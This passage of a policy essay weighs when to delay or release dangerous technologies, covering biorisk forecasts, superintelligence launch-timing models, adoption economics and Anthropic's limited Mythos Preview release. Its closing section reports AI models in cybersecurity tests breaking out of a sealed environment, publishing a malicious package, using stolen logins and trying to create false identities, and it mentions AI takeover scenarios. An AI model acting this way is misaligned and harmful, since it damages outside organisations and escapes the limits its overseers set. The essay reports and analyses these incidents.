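Clancy prefers the superforecasters for several reasons. Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers tended to give lower extinction risks, which suggests that they understood the opposing arguments better. He also suspects that some participants were pessimistic in general. The third who worried most about AI put the chance that a natural disaster such as an asteroid impact would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 0.14 percent, while the third who worried least put it at 0.01 percent, even though opinions about AI should have little to do with asteroids. In an earlier study, the midpoints of experts' forecasts for 2013 to 2022 add up to 2.75 biological attacks, but apparently only one took place.

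The experts may also have been unusually worried to begin with. Bridget Williams, who wrote up the biological forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute, says the organisers recruited some of them through groups that work on existential risk. The institute expects them to be more concerned than typical biosecurity specialists. Eight of the 14 were graduate students, and the experts' figure of 1 in 4,375 is based on only seven answers to the final survey on extinction.

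The superforecasters' figure is also unstable. Their median forecast of extinction from an engineered pathogen fell from 0.1 percent before the tournament to 0.01 percent after it. Using the earlier forecast would lower the break-even value of the future from about 19,000 years to about 1,900.

Accuracy so far doesn't settle the matter. By September 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, and superforecasters and experts had done about equally well, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. People with better short-range scores didn't give consistently higher or lower estimates of long-run risk. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts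 had given 8.6 percent. Underestimating AI matters for biology because AI may spread skills that only specialists now have.

A simple rule that nothing would change beat the typical individual forecaster, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. So people can do well in short-range contests by betting against rare events, even if they can't tell a 1-in-4,000 risk from a 1-in-600,000 risk. Surviving ten years of the time of perils wouldn't show which group is right either, because humanity would have at least a 99.8 percent chance of that on either group's estimates.

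### New evidence about AI

The tournament ended shortly before the release of ChatGPT. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) reached certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Safeguards would have to prevent four in five of the epidemics expected at the higher rate to cancel that increase.

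The fivefold rise in risk here comes from AI. If AI lets more people misuse biology that researchers have already published, pausing academic research would give up the benefits without delaying the danger. In Clancy's simpler model, the return on science in that case is 305 times, even with the experts' mortality figure. The study is therefore more relevant to how companies develop and release AI than to whether to fund universities.

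A randomised trial then tested how much AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt biology tasks without human guidance. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models. Of those with AI, 5.2 percent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those without it, a difference that chance could easily produce.

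So few people succeeded in either group that the trial could have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an upper bound of about 2.6 times. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn many novices into capable laboratory workers, but it can't show what the much stronger models released since then would do.

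In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results before they came out. The median forecast was that 27 percent of the novices with AI would complete the core tasks. Superforecasters expected 16 percent and virologists 40 percent, so the virologists, who knew the most about laboratory work, were the furthest off. This somewhat supports Clancy's preference for superforecasters, though the groups were small. The same kind of forecaster had underestimated how well AI would do on written tests but overestimated how much it would help in the laboratory.

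After learning the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. They said they would put the chance at 0.7 percent if, in a future trial, 25 percent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it.

### What an average leaves out

The experts' forecasts imply an average of 3 million extra deaths a year, though in most years there would be none. About three-fifths of that average comes from the 1-in-4,375 yearly chance that everyone dies. A programme that stopped every engineered pandemic except those that would kill everyone would therefore leave most of the average in place.

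The median can also hide the forecasts of the people who are most worried. Suppose five forecasters put the chance of extinction at 0.01 percent and two put it at 5 percent. The median is 0.01 percent, but the mean is about 1.4 percent, more than 140 times as high. In the real tournament, at least two of the 14 biological risk experts gave more than a 25 percent chance that an engineered pathogen would kill over 1 percent of humanity by 2100. Clancy did not build a separate estimate from the most pessimistic forecasts because they implied that the dangerous period had already begun.

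The AI study's threshold of 100,000 deaths also doesn't show how likely much larger epidemics are. The median expert's estimate of the annual probability of crossing the threshold rose by 1.2 percentage points, but the expected number of deaths depends on how far beyond it an epidemic would go. If each extra epidemic killed 100,000 people, the added risk to an average person would be far below even the superforecasters' figure. For the added risk to reach Clancy's break-even of 0.13 percent, each would have to kill about 11 percent of humanity on average, or nearly 900 million people. Forecasts meant to guide decisions about faster science should therefore give separate probabilities for 100,000 deaths, 100 million deaths and extinction.

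## Decide how long a dangerous technology is worth waiting for

Delaying a dangerous technology is worthwhile as long as another year of safety work removes more risk than the year of waiting adds. Delay gives researchers time to make a disastrous launch less likely, but wars, pandemics and ordinary diseases keep killing people whom the technology might save. How long to wait therefore depends partly on which of these deaths one counts.

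Damon Binder published a minimal model of this choice in 2021, and Bostrom lists it among the forerunners of his own model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026).

### Binder's rule

In Binder's model, people can launch superintelligence whenever they like. If the launch succeeds, humanity is safe for good, and if it fails, everyone dies. Safety work lowers the risk of failure at a rate of k a year. Until the launch, other dangers could end civilisation, with a hazard rate of m a year.

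Waiting a little longer lowers the launch risk by k × risk a year. It also costs m × (1 − risk) a year, because a war or a pandemic might come first and destroy the chance of a successful launch. The gain and the cost are equal, and it is time to launch, when

remaining launch risk = m/(m + k).

Suppose launching today would carry a 20 percent risk and k is 0.2, so the risk halves about every three and a half years.

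| Background hazard, m | Best wait | Risk at launch | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 18.5 years | 0.5% | 98% |
| 1% a year | 7.2 years | 4.8% | 89% |
| 2.5% a year | 2.9 years | 11% | 83% |

Launching at once would give an 80 percent chance of success in every row.

The first row suits someone who counts only human extinction, since Trammell and Aschenbrenner used 0.1 percent as today's hazard rate. The second might suit a government that fears its own country's destruction in a nuclear war. The third is roughly ordinary human mortality, because people now alive have about 40 years left on average. Two people who agree on how dangerous AI is and how quickly safety research is progressing can therefore want to wait three years and more than eighteen years respectively, because they differ on which dangers other than AI to count.

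The background hazard should include only losses that a successful launch would prevent. Ordinary deaths are a reason to hurry if superintelligence would cure ageing and disease. If it would prevent nuclear war but not ageing, deaths from old age would happen either way and shouldn't shorten the wait.

The speed of safety work matters just as much, and nobody has measured it. With the same starting risk of 20 percent, the best waits are:

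| Rate of safety progress, k | m = 0.1% | m = 1% | m = 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 72 years | Launch now | Launch now |
| 0.2 | 18.5 years | 7.2 years | 2.9 years |
| 1 | 5.3 years | 3.0 years | 2.1 years |

If safety research is very productive, everyone wants to wait a few years. If it is slow, the best choice is either to launch today or to wait for most of a lifetime, depending on the background hazard assumed.

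The rule also shows how publishing a safety technique could backfire. A ruler who mainly fears his own death or defeat might use a background hazard of 2.5 percent, and so launch once the risk falls to 11 percent. If a new technique cuts the risk from 20 to 10 percent, he launches immediately. Without the technique, other countries would have had about three years to persuade or stop him.

### How much risk economic growth is worth

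Binder's model leaves out wealth. Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (working paper, 2023; American Economic Review: Insights, 2024) asks how much extinction risk people should accept for faster growth. In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year for as long as people use it, and each year of use carries a 1 percent risk of extinction. People choose how many years to use it, and if they survive, they keep the higher consumption forever. Jones says he made up the risk figures to illustrate the choice.

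A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or six times annual consumption per person. By the reasoning in Jones's game of Russian roulette, a 1 percent risk of death from one more year of AI is therefore an expected loss of 6 percent of a year's consumption. That year also brings growth worth 10 percent, so it is worth having. People should stop once they are so rich that a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption, because the expected loss then equals the benefit.

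How soon that happens depends on γ, the measure from the growth models of how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

| γ | Years of use | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the risk is 2 percent a year, the loss is already 12 percent in the first year, and people should not use the AI for any of these values of γ. A poor person should accept more risk than a rich one, because extra consumption is worth more to someone who has little.

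In Jones's second model, adopting AI carries a one-time risk of extinction. The table shows the largest risk worth taking for each of three possible benefits. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and people live for 100 years on average.

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% a year and lives of 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
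| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Infinite consumption is worth so little when γ is 2 because wellbeing then has an upper limit, as in the growth models. On Jones's scale, a year at today's consumption is worth 6 and a year with infinite consumption is worth 7. Taking a large risk of losing 6 to gain 1 would be foolish, especially since ordinary growth will provide some of that gain anyway.

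Longer lives don't have this limit. A second century of life can be as good as the first, so halving the death rate justifies a risk of more than 25% even when extra wealth justifies almost none. The case for taking large risks with AI therefore depends much more on medicine than on wealth.

Jones also finds that giving more weight to the future can raise the acceptable risk above 90 percent if AI lengthens lives, because every later generation would live longer too. This result depends on longer lives increasing the number of people alive at any time, as they do in his examples. If people had fewer children and the population stayed the same, longer lives would not add to the total number of years lived, and this argument for accepting such a high risk would no longer hold.

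*The Economics of p(doom)*, by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, reaches a more cautious conclusion than Jones's figures for longer lives suggest. In its best scenario, AI shares human goals and the economy grows about as fast as computing hardware, historically 20 to 30 percent a year. In the bad scenarios, an AI with other goals takes over and humanity dies out, immediately or later. Growiec and Prettner find that a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to avoid those outcomes, and might give up the technology altogether if the risk couldn't be eliminated.

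Growiec and Prettner's caution comes from the same upper limit on wellbeing that produces Jones's low figures when γ is 2 or 3. They say that only assuming the value of a year of life can rise without limit would overturn their result, and that even then the planner would give up a remarkable amount for safety. But Jones's last column shows that more years of life, and not only better ones, can justify a large risk. On the other hand, Growiec and Prettner consider only AI takeover and leave out accidents and deliberate misuse, so the total danger would be greater than they assume.

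Spending on safety can also shorten the wait. In the second table above, with a background hazard of 1 percent, raising k from 0.2 to 1 shortens the best wait before launch from about seven years to three and cuts the risk at launch from 4.8 to 1 percent. People who want superintelligence soon therefore have a strong reason to pay for safety research.

Jones acknowledges that his models don't include the option of waiting while the technology gets safer. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, added that option, along with economic growth from sources other than AI. In August 2025 he reported that, because of an error, his program had selected a pause length that was better than similar lengths but not the best overall. In the corrected version, some pause is best in certain cases.

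### Bostrom's surgery comparison

Bostrom's paper is about the benefits to people alive today. He rejects the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because a healthy person who declines to play is safe. He compares humanity instead to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die during an operation but will certainly die without one. About 170,000 people already die every day. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that superintelligence would kill everyone, and Bostrom replies that everyone now alive will also die if nobody builds it.

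His first calculation compares launching immediately with never launching. Without superintelligence, people have 40 years left on average. With it, he assumes that medicine gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old permanently, which means living for about 1,400 years on average. Launching then raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, for any risk below about 97 percent.

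The 97 percent figure is the risk at which launching superintelligence immediately is no worse than never launching it. It doesn't show that a 97 percent risk is acceptable when people could wait for a lower one. If superintelligence adds only 20 years to people's lives, the break-even risk drops to 33 percent. The calculation also gives the thousandth year of life the same weight as the next one. If people instead discount the future by 3 percent a year, the break-even risk drops from 97 percent to 44 percent.

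Bostrom then lets people choose the launch date. His formula is close to Binder's:

risk at launch = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k).

Here m₀ is the death rate before launch, 2.5 percent a year, and m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch, about 0.07 percent. With the earlier starting risk of 20 percent and k of 0.2, the best wait is 3.1 years. If success would add only 20 years to people's lives, the best wait is 8.4 years, because they would lose less from each year of delay.

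*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delays for a wide range of assumptions, including these.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

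The longest delays are worthwhile when the starting risk is high and safety progress is fairly slow. If progress is fast, the danger soon becomes small. If it is extremely slow, people who wait give up years of life for very little safety.

Bostrom adds assumptions one at a time. Discounting the future usually lengthens the wait, because it reduces the value of the centuries to be gained. A better quality of life after launch shortens the wait. People may also value extra years less the more they already have, which makes them more careful. With all these assumptions included, someone facing a starting risk of 50 percent that falls by 10 percent a year should wait 8.4 years. Even after that delay, the launch would have a 20.6 percent chance of killing everyone, a gamble that most people would consider terrible.

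### Who gains from hurrying

Remaining lifespans vary widely around the average of 40 years. With a starting risk of 20 percent and k of 0.2, Bostrom's formula implies that someone with 10 years left should want an immediate launch, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait five years. He adds that people whose lives are going badly have less to lose and more to gain. He concludes that the launch should come sooner if policy gives extra weight to the worst off.

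The formula exaggerates how much young people should hurry. It uses a constant death rate for each person, but a healthy 20-year-old already has the low death rate that Bostrom expects from superintelligence. A year's delay takes almost nothing off that person's life expectancy, and the loss becomes serious only decades later. The young could therefore wait much longer than five years if they cared only about how long they would live.

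Progress against ageing by other means would also justify a longer wait. Bostrom considers a case where artificial general intelligence already exists and the launch risk starts at 50 percent. The best pause is then 1.3 years at today's death rates, but 6.3 years if other medicine has already made people as long-lived as superintelligence would. If people also discount the future by 1.5 percent a year instead of 3, it is 14.9 years. He thinks such a medical breakthrough is more plausible if advanced AI takes several decades to arrive. He would want a shorter pause if near-AGI systems made the world more dangerous, such as by spreading the ability to make bioweapons.

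### Getting the capability quickly, then pausing

The models so far assume that safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom expects it to improve fastest just after AGI exists but before people deploy it widely, because researchers could then study the real system and use it in their work. In one of his scenarios, the launch risk falls by 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years, 25 percent a year for the next year, 5 percent a year for the following five years, and 2 percent a year after that. The risk therefore falls by almost half in the first 1.3 years, then by less than a quarter of what remains over the next five.

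If AGI already exists in this scenario, a starting risk of 20 or 50 percent warrants a pause of 1.3 years, which leaves a risk at launch of about 10 or 26 percent, respectively. A starting risk of 80 percent warrants a pause of 6.3 years, which leaves about 32 percent.

Bostrom also asks whether reaching AGI sooner would help. Suppose AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5 percent a year until then. If the starting risk is 20 or 50 percent, the best plan is to build AGI immediately, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years. At 80 percent, there is no reason to bring the launch forward, and the best launch date is about seven years away. His advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach AGI quickly and then take time before deploying it.

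The advice to move quickly depends on the assumption that hurrying does no harm beyond the loss of some years of safety work. If hurried laboratories built systems that were harder to understand or control, the pause would have to make up for that too. Rapid progress during the pause is also an assumption, though a plausible one, because researchers can learn things from a finished system that they can't learn from a weaker one.

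It may also be hard to pause at that moment. Bostrom thinks the most attractive pause is for the leading developer to use its lead over competitors to take extra precautions, because this needs no new authority and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he puts current leads at a few months, so a pause of 1.3 years would need competitors to stop too, just when the technology had become most valuable to them. Anyone who supports speed now because they expect a pause later should explain who will make that pause happen.

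Bostrom also models safety tests, which make it better to let the results guide the launch date than to fix it in advance. A system fails a test with a probability equal to its current risk, so one with a 20 percent chance of killing everyone would still pass four times out of five. Passing therefore doesn't show that a system is safe, though the tests can identify a terrible one. In a scenario where AGI is five years away, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. In another scenario, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years but slightly raises the risk. The tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

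### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, partly because nobody can simply choose a launch date. He lists many ways a badly made pause, or even a campaign for one, could do harm.

If a pause comes too early and seems pointless, people may refuse another when it would help. Computer hardware and algorithms could also keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances explosively once it ends. A similar jump lowered the risk in one case in Gan's model, but Bostrom worries that society would have no chance to get used to weaker systems first.

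The work could also move to less careful developers or less cooperative countries. An exemption for national security might shift it to the armed forces, with more emphasis on destructive uses and less public oversight. An international ban with strong enforcement could prevent this, but the enforcers might become the basis of a worldwide dictatorship.

Finally, a temporary pause might never end. When the launch date arrives, the people in charge may decide to wait a little longer, and may do the same at each new date. If they are always fairly young and healthy, waiting will always suit them, even though earlier generations have died in the meantime.

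Bostrom gives no probabilities for these possibilities. Stricter enforcement makes a pause harder to evade but more likely to become permanent. He also grants that a failed campaign could do some good, for example by persuading governments to fund safety research instead. The list is most useful for checking a specific plan, as a later section does.

### Counting only people alive today

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was appalled by the paper. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects first that it counts only people now alive, although Bostrom's earlier work did much to make others care about the far future. Bostrom states this limit openly and leaves future generations for later work. Häggström calls this a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown a reckless conclusion as the mere result of a calculation. He thinks researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first,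 especially if policymakers may take it literally.

He also objects that the paper measures people's wellbeing and mostly ignores what they want. He doubts that an average person would accept even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He argues that a decision to risk everyone's life should have their informed consent. Requiring consent from everyone would amount to a ban, so he suggests requiring it from a solid majority of the world's population. A critic in the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* similarly objected to the surgery comparison because patients decide for themselves, while here a planner decides for everyone by adding up their life-years.

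Bostrom answered in that discussion that one can work out the consequences of a choice without settling who ought to make it, just as a patient might want an analysis of the risks before deciding on an operation. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but the calculation doesn't replace consent, and the technology would also put people at risk who never agreed to it.

Bostrom says that wanting one's children to live well is a reason to wait longer, but wanting one's parents to live is a reason to wait less. These two concerns may roughly cancel out. But wanting humanity to continue after everyone now alive is gone favours only caution. Bostrom agreed that this concern would need the separate analysis he had set aside.

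Another critic asked what would have happened if earlier generations had reasoned this way. Each might have risked humanity's future for a slim hope of immortality. If five generations in a row had accepted a 20 percent risk of extinction for their own benefit, humanity would have had about a one in three chance of surviving.

A defender of Bostrom argued that most people care mainly about themselves, their families and their friends, and cited falling birth rates as evidence. The claim may be true, but people can choose to have few children and still want humanity to survive.

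Bostrom replied that he would not argue that his approach is correct, or "the one I would all-things-considered endorse". He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated moral view and wanted to see what that part implies. In 2003 he had shown that very long delays can be best for humanity as a whole if they lower existential risk.

We can use the earlier example to calculate how much this matters. The launch risk again starts at 20 percent and k is 0.2. The death rate before the launch is 2.5 percent a year, and the risk of extinction from other dangers is 0.1 percent a year.

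| Wait | Chance of extinction, from the launch or before it | Life expectancy of people alive today |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 1,120 years |
| 3 years | 11% | 1,159 years |
| 10 years | 3.7% | 1,070 years |
| 18.5 years | 2.3% | 892 years |

Three years is about the best wait for people alive today. Waiting ten years instead would shorten their life expectancy by 8 percent and cut the chance of extinction by about two-thirds. Someone who gives future generations even modest weight would probably accept that tradeoff, but might hesitate to wait another eight and a half years, which would shorten life expectancy far more and reduce the chance of extinction much less. Anyone who cites Bostrom's short delays in support of a policy should therefore say whether that policy is meant to serve only people alive today.

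## Judge whether early release teaches enough to lower risk

Releasing a dangerous technology early can make it safer if the first failures are small and people fix their causes before larger ones follow. The timing models in the last section mostly leave this out, because in them safety improves with time or laboratory work. Many technologists think the most important lessons come from ordinary use. If they are right, people would learn little from a long wait before release.

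### Trial and error against anticipation

Wildavsky made the general case in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers, with resilience, which means coping with dangers nobody predicted and learning from them. He attacked what he called "trial without error", the rule that nobody may try something new until they can show it will do no harm. The same drug or machine often brings both danger and safety, so a rule that blocks the danger blocks the safety too. Precautions against predicted disasters also use up money and attention that people may need for disasters they didn't predict.

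Wildavsky accepted anticipation for dangers that people can predict well and know how to prevent. This leaves out catastrophes that are both hard to predict and impossible to recover from, which may include an engineered pandemic or an uncontrollable AI.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used similar reasoning in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023) to argue for releasing a series of gradually stronger systems. He argued that this would give people and governments time to adapt while the stakes were low, and that developers would avoid having only one chance to get things right. Altman added that OpenAI would change this policy if the dangers of release came to outweigh the benefits. By September 2026, it had partly changed the policy. OpenAI judged that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability and planned to limit the strongest of those abilities to trusted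 testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology*, also prefer strengthening society's resilience to harm from AI over restricting who may have powerful models. A restriction works only if every company and country able to build such a model complies, and their number grows as costs fall. Restriction also concentrates the technology in a few firms, which makes a single failure more serious. Models often lack the context to identify harmful requests. A marketer and a fraudster may both ask for a persuasive email, so filtering the recipient's email may protect people better than having the model refuse.

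Their argument relies on AI spreading through the economy over decades, which would give people time to notice and fix mistakes. It is weaker for a capability if its first few users could do great damage with it.

### A model of gradual adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how fast a society should adopt a technology that might be disastrous. Each industry can keep an old, safe technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows at the start whether the new technology has a very harmful use. If it does, the harm appears at an unpredictable time, and some industries that have switched can't switch back.

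In their example, there is a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming. If it is, it has a 5 percent chance of arriving in any given year, so the average wait is 20 years. Each year without a disaster is therefore mildly good news. The planner's belief that one is coming falls according to

new belief = 0.2 × e^(−0.05t) ÷ (0.2 × e^(−0.05t) + 0.8),

where t is the number of years so far. After 20 quiet years the belief is down to 8.4 percent.

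An industry should switch when

this year's gain > chance of disaster this year × chance of being stuck × lasting loss.

At the start, the chance of disaster this year is 1 percent (20 percent of 5 percent), and the chance of being stuck is one half. The lasting loss includes the harm in all later years and the output the old technology would have produced. As the belief falls and the new technology improves, more industries meet the condition, starting with those where misuse would do the least harm.

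Acemoglu and Lensman let the yearly harm range from one to five times an industry's output. The old technology improves by 2 percent a year, and people discount the future by 4 percent. The table applies their formula to two speeds of improvement.

| Year | Belief that a disaster is coming | Industries switched, if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year | If it improves by 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
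| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1.2% | 100% | 100% |

The better technology starts a little earlier but takes much longer to spread, because harm grows with the technology's power. At a discount rate of 4 percent, a loss that starts at $1 a year is worth $71 in total if it grows by 2.6 percent a year, and $500 if it grows by 3.8 percent. Delay also gives up a smaller share of the faster-growing technology's value, since the first 40 years account for only 8 percent of its total discounted output, compared with about 43 percent for the slower-growing one.

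This result holds only when the harm is larger than the industry's output. For smaller harms, Acemoglu and Lensman find that a faster-improving technology should spread faster. The effect in the table is so strong because 3.8 percent is very close to the 4 percent discount rate. The case for starting slowly applies more generally, since it requires only that people can't fully undo the harm and that their beliefs become more accurate over time.

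Private firms would switch faster than the planner because they bear only part of the harm. In one version, a firm's misuse of the technology would do society harm worth five times the firm's output, but the firm would count only about 2.2 times its output. By the same formula, firms would finish switching after roughly 30 and 40 years, instead of 43 and 59.

Industries may also switch to the new technology in the wrong order. Social media companies, in Acemoglu and Lensman's example, might profit from AI-made disinformation that is disastrous for democracy. A uniform tax would delay every industry without changing the order. A separate tax for each industry could correct it, but regulators would have to know a great deal about the harms. A regulatory sandbox is simpler. It lets low-harm industries use the technology freely and keeps the others out until the technology has proved fairly safe.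 *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) finds a similar policy for a regulator who doesn't know what developers will learn and can't rely on them to report it truthfully. The policy with the best worst-case result is a fixed tax on risky research plus a hard limit on the amount of experimentation.

### If people learn only from use

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns at the same rate whether every industry uses the technology or none does. They chose this for simplicity, and because people may recognise many kinds of misuse before a technology is widespread. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and considers the opposite case, in which society discovers harm only through use, and sooner when more people use the technology.

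His model has two periods. Suppose, with invented numbers, that full use brings a benefit of 1 in each period, that a harmful technology also does damage of 3, and that the future counts as much as the present. If 40 percent of such technologies are harmful, the expected result of the first period is 1 − 0.4 × 3, a loss of 0.2. But full use reveals whether the technology is harmful. People stop using it if it is, and otherwise gain 1 in the second period, so the second period is worth 0.6 on average. The trial is therefore worth 0.4 overall, despite the expected loss in the first period.

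The answer changes if people can't stop.

| Chance that the technology is harmful | Use can stop | Use can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Adopt fully at once | Start with about 58% of uses |
| 40% | Adopt fully at once | Don't start |

So economists who agree about the size of the benefits and harms can still disagree about how fast to deploy, because they have different views of where knowledge comes from. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might teach people more or might increase the risk, and they suggest that later work consider experiments in a few industries. Neither model includes a harm that destroys everyone in the first period, before learning could help.

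### What the mistakes have to be like

For small risks, the comparison comes down to a simple rule. Early release lowers the total risk when

risk added by early release < later risk × chance that the flaw shows × chance that the fix is in place in time.

Suppose a flaw in a family of AI models will create a 2 percent risk of catastrophe once much stronger versions are in use. This figure is also invented.

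| Kind of flaw | Chance that it shows early | Chance of a fix in time | Largest early risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious and easy to fix | 90% | 80% | 1.44% |
| Hard to notice | 10% | 80% | 0.16% |
| Obvious but slow to fix | 90% | 10% | 0.18% |

Early release has to meet four conditions to lower risk. People have to be able to see the errors to learn from them. The damage has to be limited, so that the release doesn't itself cause the catastrophe. Someone has to be able to withdraw or repair the product. A company can switch off a chatbot that runs on its own computers, but Moonshot can't recall Kimi K3 from everyone who has downloaded it. Finally, fixes have to spread faster than use does. If the number of users doubles every month, a flaw that takes six months to fix reaches 64 times as many people as it did at the start.

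Developers also have to learn something from early release that they wouldn't learn from a closed test. If fifty testers would find the flaw, releasing the technology to a million users adds risk without teaching developers anything more.

### Mythos Preview and the defenders' head start

In April 2026, Anthropic tried a middle course between releasing a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public and keeping it to itself. The model was better than almost any human at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company had no plans to make it generally available. Anthropic instead gave access to 11 outside partners: Google, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Cisco, Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software.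 It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and offered up to $100 million in free use. This was an example of differential technological development, because it gave defenders first access to a tool that works for both attack and defence.

They found a flaw that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. According to Anthropic's May 2026 update on *Project Glasswing*, the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software in about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had helped it find in a previous version.

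The effect also shows up in public records. Epoch AI, a research group, counted the serious flaws published by 21 major software organisations. The June count was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly count before the Mythos announcement. Some of that rise may come from more people looking for flaws.

Fixing flaws went much more slowly, especially in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By late May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source projects and knew of 75 that had been patched. Some maintainers asked it to slow down because they needed more time. By 2 November, Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure dashboard (2026) listed 5,087 reported flaws of all severities found by various Claude models, and 629 of them, about one in eight, had been patched. The true share may be somewhat higher, because some reports were recent, some may be false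 alarms and Anthropic may not know of every patch. Even after a patch is released, users remain exposed until they install it.

Companies that fixed their own code did better. In three weeks, business customers used a weaker, publicly available Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws. The difference suggests that an early start helps defenders most when they have staff ready to use it.

How long the head start lasts depends on rivals. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and might release them without safeguards against misuse. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project, including suppliers of power, water and health care. It also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need such tools eventually. It also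 limited later Mythos models to vetted users, but in October it began letting security professionals apply for one of three levels of access.

Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that defenders need wide access, but restriction was still useful for a while. The limited release did well on three of the four conditions: outside security firms confirmed 94 percent of the flaws they checked, few organisations had the model, and Anthropic could cut off their access. It did badly on the fourth, the speed of fixes. A longer delay before general release would help only if maintainers used it to clear the backlog, so paying more people to write and install patches may do as much for safety as several extra months.

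The release also gave policymakers evidence about AI's dangers. Amodei recalls in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic didn't know exactly what form those dangers would take. It feared that early laws would miss the real risks, so it supported rules that made developers disclose their safety procedures and tests. Amodei now wants binding tests, and gives Mythos Preview as the leading example of evidence that the risks have arrived. That evidence came from laboratory work and a few dozen partners, without a public release, so lab learning worked quite well for studying AI's ability to break into computers.

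### Tests that reached real systems

Closed testing is also dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of a sealed environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that three Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January.

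In the tests, the models were instructed to break into fictional targets and told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left them connected. In the case that worried Anthropic most, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, where it stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 outside systems. The model also used stolen login details to get into a security company's database. In another case, an internal research model stopped its attack once it recognised that the target was real.

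The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in its own tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Mythos 5 took most of these actions, which included attempts to create false online identities. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

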